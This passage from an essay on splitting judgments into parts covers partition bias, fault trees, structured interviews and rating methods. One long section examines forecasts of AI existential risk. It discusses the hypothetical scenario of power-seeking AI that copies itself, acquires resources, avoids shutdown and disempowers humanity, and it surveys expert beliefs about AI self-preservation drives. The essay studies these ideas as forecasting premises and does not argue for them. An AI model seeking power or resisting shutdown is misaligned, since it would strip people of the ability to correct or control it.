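These results concern a single question that lists some cases. They are less of a challenge to the other half of the theory, which is about people who give a separate number for each case. If the buyer puts the chance of a fire from a gnawed cable at 1 in 100,000, that adds a little to the total, however odd the example is. Fault trees generally require separate numbers, so an inflated total is probably the more common danger with them if the tree is reasonably complete.

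### The pull towards equal shares

People also tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they are offered. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen documented this in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They suspect that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust for what they know, but not by enough. A simple way to write this is

pᵢ = λqᵢ + (1 − λ)/n,

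where pᵢ is the answer for category i, qᵢ is what the person would say without the bias, n is the number of categories, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the person's actual knowledge.

The buyer's earlier estimates implied that installation accounts for about 65% of the fire risk. Suppose λ is 0.5. With five categories, the buyer will attribute 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 20%, or about 42%, of fires to installation. If the questionnaire splits installation into wiring and mounting, installation has two of six categories and its share rises to about 49%. If the only choices are "installation" and "anything else", its share is about 57%. A manufacturer that wanted to draw attention away from its installers would therefore prefer the five-category list.

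This bias could explain why people assigned more failures to a branch of the car tree when it was split in two, but it cannot fully explain the results when branches were removed. The pruned trees had four categories, so an equal share would have been 25%. The catch-all branch should have received between 44% and 61%, so a pull towards 25% would still have left it above 25%. All three groups that saw a pruned tree gave it less than 25%. Something else must have lowered their estimates, probably a failure to think of the missing causes.

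Wording alone can suggest different categories. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) reports an experiment in which some people judged the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. Others judged the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The questions are equivalent, but the first tends to pull answers towards 1 in 2 and the second towards 1 in 7. The same pattern appeared when people had some relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant, people gave a median probability of 40% that she would get an offer when the question's wording suggested yes or no, and 23% when it suggested a comparison with the other applicants.

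The original groups had only 20 to 74 people each. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans. They found the effect again for the weather, a sports league and the job applicant, though it was weaker. They found no consistent effect on a question about share prices, or on a choice between a sure $10 and a $50 bet on the same kind of event. In the original, 23% of people took the bet with one wording and 11% with the other. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, which seems fair for probability judgments. It is less certain that the bias is strong enough to change what people do.

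### Precautions

The way a judgment is split into parts has framing effects, and the person who draws the tree controls them. An analyst can make a hazard look smaller, without changing any facts, by merging it with another branch or moving it into "other". The experiments suggest some precautions against this, and researchers have tested a couple of others.

The simplest remedy is to ask people to search for missing causes before they give any numbers. If people leave too little for the catch-all branch mainly because missing causes don't come to mind, those who first list more causes themselves should leave more for it. Listing every major branch from the start should help for the same reason, and a short label for each may be enough, since detail matters so little. Defining the branches clearly should reduce the ambiguity that Russo and Kolzow found.

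Asking about frequencies instead of probabilities can also help. Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of the parts exceeded the whole by less when people judged frequencies. So an assessor might ask how many of 100,000 batteries will catch fire from each cause, rather than how likely a particular battery is to do so.

Decision analysts have also proposed using subtraction to remove the pull towards equal shares. Suppose the buyer answers only two-way questions, such as whether a fire would come from installation or from something else. With λ at 0.5, each answer is half the buyer's belief plus 25 points from the pull. The buyer would say 61% for "installation or charging control" and 28% for "charging control" alone. Subtracting the second from the first removes the 25 points and leaves about 32 for installation, which is half of the 65% the buyer believes. Doing the same for every cause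 and scaling the results to add up to 100% recovers the buyer's original beliefs. The method depends on the pull being equally strong in each question, and the evidence that it works with real people is preliminary.

None of these methods can fill the catch-all branch with causes nobody can think of. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. An analyst who treated the five systems as independent would have thought this nearly impossible. The physicist John Holdren, quoted by Slovic and colleagues, argued that nuclear plants are so complex that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis makes the tiny calculated probability of an accident meaningless.

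The arithmetic supports his view when the calculated probability is very small. Suppose a fault tree gives a 1 in a million chance of an accident per year, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it omits a cause with a yearly probability of 1 in 100. The omission adds 10 in a million, so the true figure should be 11 times the calculated one. About 90% of the risk is then in the catch-all branch, and making the named branches more precise would hardly change the total.

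Accident records can help because they include failures from causes that nobody had listed. Slovic and colleagues reported that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled. Engineers at the time usually did not calculate a failure probability for a new dam. If an engineer's fault tree had given a probability of 1 in 100,000, that record would have been a good reason to ask what the tree left out. A new kind of system has no such record, so someone has to estimate the figure for "anything else" by judgment.

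## What happened when forecasters split the risk of an AI catastrophe into steps?

Advanced AI has no long accident record, and several forecasters have estimated its risk to humanity by splitting it into steps. All the steps must happen for the catastrophe to occur, so forecasters multiply their probabilities. In a fault tree, by contrast, any one cause is usually enough to produce the failure. Naming more steps may lower the total estimate, although naming more causes tends to raise it, as support theory predicts.

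The best-known forecasts of this kind date from 2021 to 2023. AI has advanced a lot since then, so these forecasts are now more useful as evidence about how people forecast than as estimates of the risk.

### Six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote the most detailed one for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is about AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Carlsmith worries that a system with the wrong objectives might try to take power from humans, because power helps with almost any objective.

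He divided the route to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The probability of the whole chain is then

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5).

The formula is exact, so any error must come from the numbers people put into it or from catastrophes that happen in some other way. Carlsmith's numbers were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5% by 2070. He would have added a percentage point or two as a catch-all branch for catastrophes that did not fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

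He never claimed that the figure was stable. Using low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. The experiments on life satisfaction suggest that mood has only a small effect on a single answer, but small effects compound when answers are multiplied. If a gloomy mood raised each of the first five probabilities by a tenth of its value, the total would rise by about 60%.

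Splitting the risk made it easier to see where people disagreed. Twelve reviewers commented on the draft, and their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest figure, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65%. Thorstad put the third premise, about how hard it is to build safe systems, at 0.1%, and Kokotajlo put it at 75%. For the fifth premise, that AI would permanently disempower humanity, Thorstad gave 0.5% and Kokotajlo gave 95%. Those two premises account for most of the difference between their totals.

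Thorstad's review asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. His later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis and that none of its leading defenses establishes one, so anyone who thinks he is wrong knows which claim to defend. If the two men had exchanged only their estimates, "65%" and "practically zero", they would first have had to work out what they disagreed about.

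### The superforecasters' numbers

The forecasting company Good Judgment then recruited superforecasters to review the same argument. Twenty-one of them gave probabilities independently in 2022. They later discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could update their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, with a spreadsheet of the individual answers. The superforecasters' figures in the table are medians.

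| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 50% | 58% |
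| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| *Product of the six figures* | *5.1%* | *0.9%* | *0.2%* |
| *Overall figure* | *5%* | *0.3%* | *1%* |

The superforecasters of 2023 gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. Multiplying their probabilities for the first four premises gives a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage, close to Carlsmith's 14%. They differed over whether people would regain control after such damage, and over how bad it would be if people didn't.

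Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters. His report defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for this premise with his 95% would have raised their product to only 0.5%. He moved only somewhat towards their view, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and superforecasters have less of a track record on questions about the distant future.

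The last two rows can be consistent even though the superforecasters' overall figure in 2023 was about five times the product of their medians. Without anyone making a mistake, the median of several people's products can differ from the product of their medians. Suppose three people judge a chain of two premises. The first gives the premises probabilities of 10% and 10%, the second 20% and 90%, and the third 90% and 20%. Their own totals are 1%, 18% and 18%, with a median of 18%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those gives only 4%.

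In 2022 the discrepancy went the other way, and the median overall figure was a third of the product of the medians. So the gap in 2023 does not show that splitting made the superforecasters underestimate the risk, nor does it rule this out, because some of them may have judged the total directly and reached a higher number.

Good Judgment's survey explained the concern that a chain of premises might produce low numbers, then asked forecasters whether the product of their six answers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly. In the spreadsheet of individual figures, 13 of the 21 superforecasters gave an overall figure about the same as that product. They may have found the product convincing, or they may simply have multiplied their answers and written down the result.

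Four people gave an overall probability that clearly differed from the product of their answers. The product was 0.007% against an overall 5% for one person, 0.4% against 15% for another, 2.8% against 5% for a third, and 16% against 12% for the fourth. The remaining four gave a range or a vague answer, or answered under two definitions that Carlsmith averaged. Among the earlier reviewers, Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, well below his overall 65%. The product was lower for four of these five people, but five is too few to establish a general tendency.

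The superforecasters also gave a 6% probability, which can be consistent with their 1% because the two questions differed. For the 6%, they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a human's, would exist by 2070. They then estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because it had lost control of AGI. The 1% did not assume AGI, and it covered only catastrophes by 2070 that followed the six premises. The same group put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, and the 130 extra years could easily explain why that is higher than 1%.

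Even that comparison is rough, because it depends on what people mean by AGI. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that Carlsmith's kind of system would be feasible by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. In that forecast, AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound economic transformation. Anyone who borrows a probability for one step from another forecast should check that it refers to the same event.

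### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Some critics think that Carlsmith's method was bound to give a low answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained it in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, to which Carlsmith added replies. Soares argued that people avoid very high probabilities because they like to look reasonably uncertain. If they give each of n steps about 50%, the total is about 1 in 2ⁿ, or 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, whatever the subject. Soares pointed out that Carlsmith's 5% lies between these two figures and worried that it was mostly a product of the method.

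The underlying problem is that forecasters may not update enough from one step to the next. If the first two steps have come true, a forecaster should suspect that whatever made them true will also make the next one true. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the real probability of all six is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶, or 27%. A forecaster who updated properly would give the first three steps 50%, 82% and 89%, and each of the others about 90%.

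Soares tried the exercise on himself. His numbers for a three-step version of the argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Choosing quickly, he then gave the six original steps 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, and got 69%. So doubling the number of steps cost him eight points, even though he knew about the effect and was trying to avoid it. That is a large shift for a change of format, but far smaller than his disagreement with Carlsmith. (He was also one person with off-the-cuff numbers and an expectation of what he would find.)

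Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He warned in his report that people may fail to imagine the earlier premises being true, that extra premises may drive the total down, and that catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. In an appendix, he cut the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. That is weak evidence against the fallacy, because he already knew his six-premise answer and deliberately kept the numbers consistent with it. He also listed the ways humanity might avoid catastrophe, and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares replied that this only repeated the problem. Survival looks 98% likely if there are six ways to avoid catastrophe, each has about a 50% chance, and any one of them is enough.

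Soares wanted a chain of things that must all go right. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that takes the problem seriously and is competent to solve it. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares used these numbers, which he did not endorse, to show that someone who assigns a moderate probability to every step can conclude that catastrophe is likely or unlikely, depending on whether the steps lead to safety or to disaster.

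Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less time, or with a less competent research community if the technical problem turned out to be easy. If humanity has a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, its overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 46%.

Another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, also wanted to start from the conditions for success. He thought that many companies and governments may be able to build dangerous AI, but that asking whether AI will disempower humanity can lead people to imagine one system and one developer. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that seized power, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them did. Lifland thought people would account for this more easily if they asked how humanity could reach a state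 in which nobody releases such a system. Carlsmith agreed that this state was important, but he thought that asking about good futures in general would bring in too many other issues, such as the misuse of well-behaved AI and risks unrelated to AI.

Carlsmith also replied more generally that some arguments really do have many independent steps. The chance of being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery, is tiny, and a forecaster shouldn't raise that estimate for fear of the multiple-stage fallacy. If a single factor affects several steps, he argued, a good split makes that factor its own step. Soares cited a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as a case of the fallacy, and Carlsmith used Donald Trump's chances of winning his party's nomination as an example. If those chances depended mostly on whether Trump was a very effective campaigner,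 a forecaster should have asked about that directly.

Nobody can check which way of splitting the future of AI into steps is right. Soares is right that multiplying moderate probabilities across many steps produces extreme totals, and Carlsmith is right that this doesn't determine how many steps there should be. Carlsmith did accept one specific criticism, and said he had been thinking about revising his fifth premise because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might be more closely connected than he had assumed. Doubling that premise's probability from 40% to 80% would by itself have raised his total from 5% to 10%.

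Researchers could measure the bias using questions that will be settled within a year. They could randomly assign forecasters to estimate the probability of each event directly, in three steps or in six. If the six-step forecasts were consistently too low, analysts could correct for it, but the same correction might not work for events decades away.

### Eight weeks of argument

If people's overall views about AI follow from their answers to subquestions, those who disagree should be able to find the subquestions they disagree on and narrow the gap by answering them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were specialists concerned about AI risk, whom Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism movement had referred. *Roots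 of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The work also appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of even that small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

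The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

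There is a mathematical limit on what any such question can do, so this result is less of a failure than it sounds. A consistent forecaster's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate their measures with two imaginary people. One puts the risk at 25% and would move to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance happened and to 29.7% if it didn't. The other starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% if the event happened and to 0.41% if it didn't.

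Suppose both have the same event in mind. The gap between them shrinks from 24 points to 2.8 if it happens and grows to 29.3 if it doesn't, so the weighted average is still 24 points. Two people who agree on how likely an answer is can never expect it to narrow their disagreement on average, however informative it is. A question can therefore be very informative even if its expected narrowing is small, and the 5% is not good evidence that people's overall views are unrelated to their views on the subquestions.

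The points on which the two groups agreed are better evidence. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They could also summarise each other's arguments well. Yet their final estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160. A person's view about the arrival of powerful AI is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous they think it is.

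They disagreed more about what would happen afterwards, including how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Much of the dispute about 2100 seems to have been about timing. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and included severe declines in population or well-being as well as extinction, the median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

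People's overall views did correlate with their answers to some subquestions, but those subquestions were broad, and most would stay open long after 2030. The answers rested on general assumptions about the world. The sceptics tended to start from the belief that the world changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. An assumption like that could shape a person's answer to every step in a chain. Splitting the question would then show what follows from the assumption without testing it, much as the battery buyer's love of a brand could raise the mark for every part.

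Concerned participants also put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that these were much use for forecasting. Splitting the risk into a six-premise argument is therefore not a neutral way to settle their dispute. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take a change of mind among peers they trust as a sign of important new information. That is sensible, but it means that an overall view can depend on other people's overall views as well as on subquestions.

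### Beliefs that go with concern about AI

In a larger survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 111 AI experts rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Those who thought that the catastrophic risks are overstated also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own and that we could always turn them off. Those who thought that researchers should worry about catastrophic risks tended to expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field calls the two outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

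The averages suggest that AI safety researchers and academics disagree more about whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly than about whether self-preservation drives will emerge. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the first question and academics 2.93, compared with 3.71 and 3.35 on the second. Similarly, the superforecasters and Carlsmith nearly agreed that AI might do enormous damage but disagreed about whether humans could then stop it. Someone who wants to understand a person's overall estimate of AI risk might learn more by asking whether humans could correct a misbehaving AI than by asking whether AI will misbehave.

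The survey has serious limits. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. As with the Pew survey, the correlations don't show whether experts are relaxed about AI because they believe people could switch it off, or believe this because they are already relaxed. Familiarity with the arguments could matter too, since 63% of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned knew the least about such ideas. Field asked participants for their views before and after they read one of four randomly assigned short texts on AI risk or a related subject. The same design could test the direction of influence if one text dealt only with whether people can switch off an advanced AI, and the researchers then checked whether overall concern also changed.

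## Does rating attributes separately reduce bias?

Splitting a judgment into subquestions adds little if people answer them all from one overall impression, as most people in the Pew survey seemed to do from their general level of worry about AI. Some procedures therefore try to have people finish the specific judgments before an overall impression can influence them.

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) propose such a procedure for boards and committees, called the mediating assessments protocol. A mediating assessment is a rating of one key attribute, used as a basis for the final decision. The idea comes from job interviews. An interviewer forms an impression within minutes, tends to ask questions that confirm it, and revises it slowly. Kahneman and his co-authors think that directors considering an acquisition do much the same.

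### The protocol, applied to a battery

The people making the decision first choose a handful of attributes. They then rate each attribute on its own evidence, without being influenced by one another or by the other attributes. They discuss the overall decision only after rating every attribute, unless they find a fact that settles it alone, such as accounting fraud at a company they hoped to buy.

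The battery buyer would write down the five subquestions before opening the brochure. Otherwise, if the brochure has four pages about cells and nothing about installation, the buyer may never ask about the installer. The buyer would then sort the evidence by part, with test reports for the cells in one folder and the installer's record in another. The buyer would rate how strongly each folder's evidence counts for or against the battery, ignoring how much that part matters. An excellent report on the cells should not raise the installer's rating.

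Comparisons can make the ratings more precise. Lovallo and colleagues describe a venture capital firm that keeps a list of the founders it has met. When the firm considers a new founder's technical skills, committee members ask whether she is comparable to the very best people on the list or closer to those in the second quartile. A battery buyer could compare a charging unit with others in the same way, but few buyers have seen enough units to do so.

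The buyer asks whether the battery is safe only after laying out all the ratings, which are 6, 6, 7, 2 and 5. Lovallo and colleagues advise against giving the attributes fixed weights, because executives reject formulas that leave no room for intuition and because attributes can interact. They recommend starting with any attribute that could rule out the option by itself. A buyer who treats installation as such an attribute would stop after seeing its rating of 2.

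In all other cases, the recombination rule is another global judgment, which the protocol delays but does not replace. In an interview reported by the NZ Herald, Kahneman described an essential purpose of the method as "to delay intuition".

A later account, *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, describes reducing noise as a primary objective. Noise is random variation between judgments that ought to agree, so the protocol could reduce it without reducing a bias the judgments share.

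### Evidence from hiring

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of the protocol. Members of the venture capital firm said it saved time and led to distinctly better decisions on several investments. But they couldn't know what they would have decided without it, and Lovallo and colleagues acknowledged that its quantitative effects would take years to assess.

Their evidence comes mainly from interviews. In 1956 Kahneman, then serving in the Israeli Army, found that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits did a poor job of predicting how the recruits would perform. He had the interviewers score six attributes separately instead, including punctuality, sociability and what the army then called "masculine pride". A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old overall ratings. Some interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, so he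 also let them give an intuitive rating at the end. That rating was useful too, and combining it with the six scores gave the best predictions.

Structured interviews also do better in larger reviews. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed decades of hiring research and estimated a correlation with later job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. At those correlations, an employer choosing between two random candidates based on the interview alone would pick the better worker about 64% of the time with structured interviews and about 56% with unstructured ones.

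However, a structured interview differs from an ordinary chat in several ways. Interviewers usually ask every candidate the same questions, base them on the job and score the answers against written standards. Kahneman's new army interview changed the questions as well as the ratings. Separate rating may explain only part of the improvement, and these comparisons don't show how much.

An experiment by Jason Dana and two colleagues (2013) suggests why the questions matter. Students predicted other students' grades from background information such as earlier grades, and sometimes also from an interview. Some interviewees were secretly answering at random. The interviewers formed impressions just as confidently from random answers as from real ones, and their predictions were worse with an interview than without. Rating attributes separately won't help if the evidence is worthless.

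### Experts' verdicts and simple formulas

In other studies, the experts themselves rated the parts, and researchers compared a formula based on those ratings with the experts' overall verdicts. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations ran in the wrong direction. But a formula based on the features that the same doctors had coded did predict survival.

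The comparison was not quite fair to the doctors, who had rated severity rather than survival time, while Einhorn had fitted the formula to survival data. But the result still raises doubts about the mediating assessments protocol. The doctors had done roughly what Kahneman and his co-authors recommend, assessing the parts before the whole, and their overall verdict was still useless for predicting survival. The army interviewers' final rating, by contrast, was of some use for prediction. One possible reason for the difference is that a pathologist may never learn how long a patient lived, and so has little chance to find out which features matter.

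Formulas can do well even when nobody has fitted them to data. The usual kind is a weighted sum,

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ,

where each z is one attribute on a common scale and each w is its weight. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed formulas whose weights were not the best possible. In one example, graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten pieces of information. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Giving all ten pieces of information equal weight produced a correlation of 0.60. Even random weights managed 0.51 on average, provided that each had the right sign, so that better test scores counted in a student's favour. Dawes had already made this point about random weights in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972).

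The statistician Howard Wainer similarly concluded that formulas with equal weights combine information better than people do, and nearly as well as the best-fitting formulas. Exact weights matter little if the attributes tend to rise and fall together, because most sensible weightings then rank the candidates in nearly the same order. A formula also gives the same result whenever the ratings are the same, which is probably why Goldberg's formulas were more accurate than the clinicians whose judgments they modeled.

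The advantage of decision rules over human judgment varies between reviews. Neumann (2021) cites a review by Nathan Kuncel and colleagues as evidence that a decision rule can make predictions of human performance 50% more accurate. For job performance, Kuncel's team found average correlations of 0.44 for rules and 0.28 for people who combined the information in their heads. In a broader review of 136 studies in medicine and psychology, William Grove and colleagues (2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%.

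This research supports splitting a judgment, but it also suggests combining the ratings with a fixed rule, which the protocol's designers advise against. The evidence favours a formula for hiring, where employers can check it against later performance. The choice is less clear for safety, partly because a weighted sum would let good cells make up for bad wiring. Researchers in the studies that favour formulas also knew which attributes to include and whether each one should raise or lower the score. An engineer assessing a new kind of system may know neither, and may have no accident record to test those choices against.

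### One at a time or all at once

*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, a study from Japan by Ito and Kashima (2024), is the most direct test of separate rating. They paid online workers to rate 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles on a five-point scale for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In one condition, workers rated a text on a single criterion, and the tasks for different criteria appeared on different days. In the other, they rated a text on all five criteria at once.

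If workers let an overall impression set every rating, a text's five ratings should be close together. They were closer when workers gave them all at once than when they gave them separately. The variance of a worker's ratings across the criteria was 37% lower for the reviews (0.338 against 0.538) and 28% lower for the profiles (0.404 against 0.558). Rating everything together made workers distinguish less between, say, a text's grammar and its logic, but the average ratings hardly changed.

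Ito and Kashima interpret this as a halo effect, which is probably partly right. But workers who rated all the criteria together also varied their ratings less across texts, by 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles, which suggests that they were more reluctant to give extreme marks. A worker's standards may also drift from day to day, which would increase the variance in the one-at-a-time condition even if there were no halo effect in either condition. Some workers took part in both conditions, including 262 of the 589 who rated profiles.

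The experiment cannot show which ratings were more accurate, because nobody knew the true quality of the texts. When Ito and Kashima needed a measure of true quality for a later analysis, they used the average of the one-at-a-time ratings, which assumes that those ratings were the accurate ones. Their results are therefore good evidence that rating attributes separately changes the ratings, but weaker evidence that it improves them.

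Organisations can also divide the work between people. *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation* (Wang, Baharav and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to divide job or university applications among evaluators. Each evaluator can assess everything about a few applicants, or one attribute of many applicants. Under the second scheme, an electrician evaluating batteries would rate the charging units of 20 models without seeing the cells or the reviews.

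One advantage is that the electrician would learn what an average charging unit looks like. Wang and colleagues told 200 online workers that 1,000 job applicants had scores between 0 and 300, and asked them to place some of those scores in the correct fifth of the distribution. Workers who saw 20 scores were off by an average of 0.84 fifths, compared with 1.14 for those who saw five. Real evaluators rarely receive an applicant's quality as a number, as these workers did, but the benefit of seeing more cases should carry over.

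Wang and colleagues studied the effect on bias only with mathematics and simulations, and the results were mixed. Suppose two evaluators rate applicants on two attributes, and one evaluator unfairly gives zeros to everyone from a certain group. If each evaluator handles half of the applicants, the bias harms only the members of the group who are assigned to the biased evaluator. If each evaluator handles one attribute for all applicants, every member of the group loses half their score, so the best of them comes first only if they are more than twice as good as the best applicant from outside the group. In the model, dividing by attribute did at least as well when the bias affected only one of the two attributes, but it was often worse when bias this extreme affected both.

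### When the overall impression does better

The strongest evidence against separate ratings comes from medical schools. In an objective structured clinical examination, students perform a task at each of several stations, such as questioning an actor who plays a patient. Examiners may tick off specific actions on a checklist, such as asking about allergies or washing hands, or they may rate the performance more broadly. We might expect the checklist to be more reliable because it looks more objective.

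Scoring a performance with a checklist is often no more reliable than giving it a single global rating. In 1998 Glenn Regehr and colleagues compared the two methods in an examination of surgical skills. Experts' global ratings were more consistent from one station to the next than checklist scores, and they better distinguished trainees at different levels. Giving the examiners a checklist as well did not improve their global ratings. A 2015 review by Jonathan Ilgen and colleagues covered 45 studies of simulated clinical tasks. Examiners watching the same performance agreed about equally well with either method, with average reliabilities of 0.78 for global ratings and 0.81 for checklists. Across stations, global ratings were more reliable, averaging 0.80 compared with 0.69 for checklists.

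Checklists can give skilled people lower scores. In 1999, Brian Hodges and colleagues gave the same examination to medical students, trainee doctors and experienced family physicians. The experienced physicians got the best global ratings but the worst checklist scores. An experienced doctor may need only a few questions to reach a diagnosis, but loses a mark for each routine question left out.

A halo effect can also make ratings consistent, so reliability alone does not show that they are accurate. For example, a charming student may impress the examiner at every station. The physicians' high global ratings are better evidence of accuracy, although examiners could presumably see which candidates were older and may have expected more of them.

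This research also uses "global" more loosely than other research on judgment. Many of the global scales in medical examinations consist of several broad ratings, such as how well a surgeon handles tissue or plans an operation. The studies therefore tend to compare a few broad attributes with dozens of small yes-or-no items. Their results are evidence against splitting a judgment very finely, but much weaker evidence against using the handful of attributes that Kahneman and his co-authors recommend. If the battery buyer replaced the installation rating with 30 boxes to tick, a careless installer who did every listed step badly could score higher than a careful one who skipped two unnecessary steps.

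Clinical examiners are also well placed to form useful impressions. They have watched many people attempt the same tasks and can see within minutes whether an approach is working, which is close to the conditions Kahneman and Klein set for skilled intuition. A broad rating can reflect the order and timing of a doctor's questions and how each one follows from the last answer, which a list of actions leaves out.

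Someone making an overall judgment can also consider a fact that nobody planned for. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who championed formulas, gave the example of a formula that predicts a professor will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. For the battery, the equivalent might be news that morning of a recall. But Meehl worried that people see such exceptions everywhere and override a good formula far too often.

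An electrician who has inspected hundreds of home batteries and returned to repair the bad ones may be able to judge workmanship at a glance, and that impression could be more useful than a checklist. It is a much weaker guide to fire risk, because the electrician has probably never seen a home battery catch fire.

### Language models as judges

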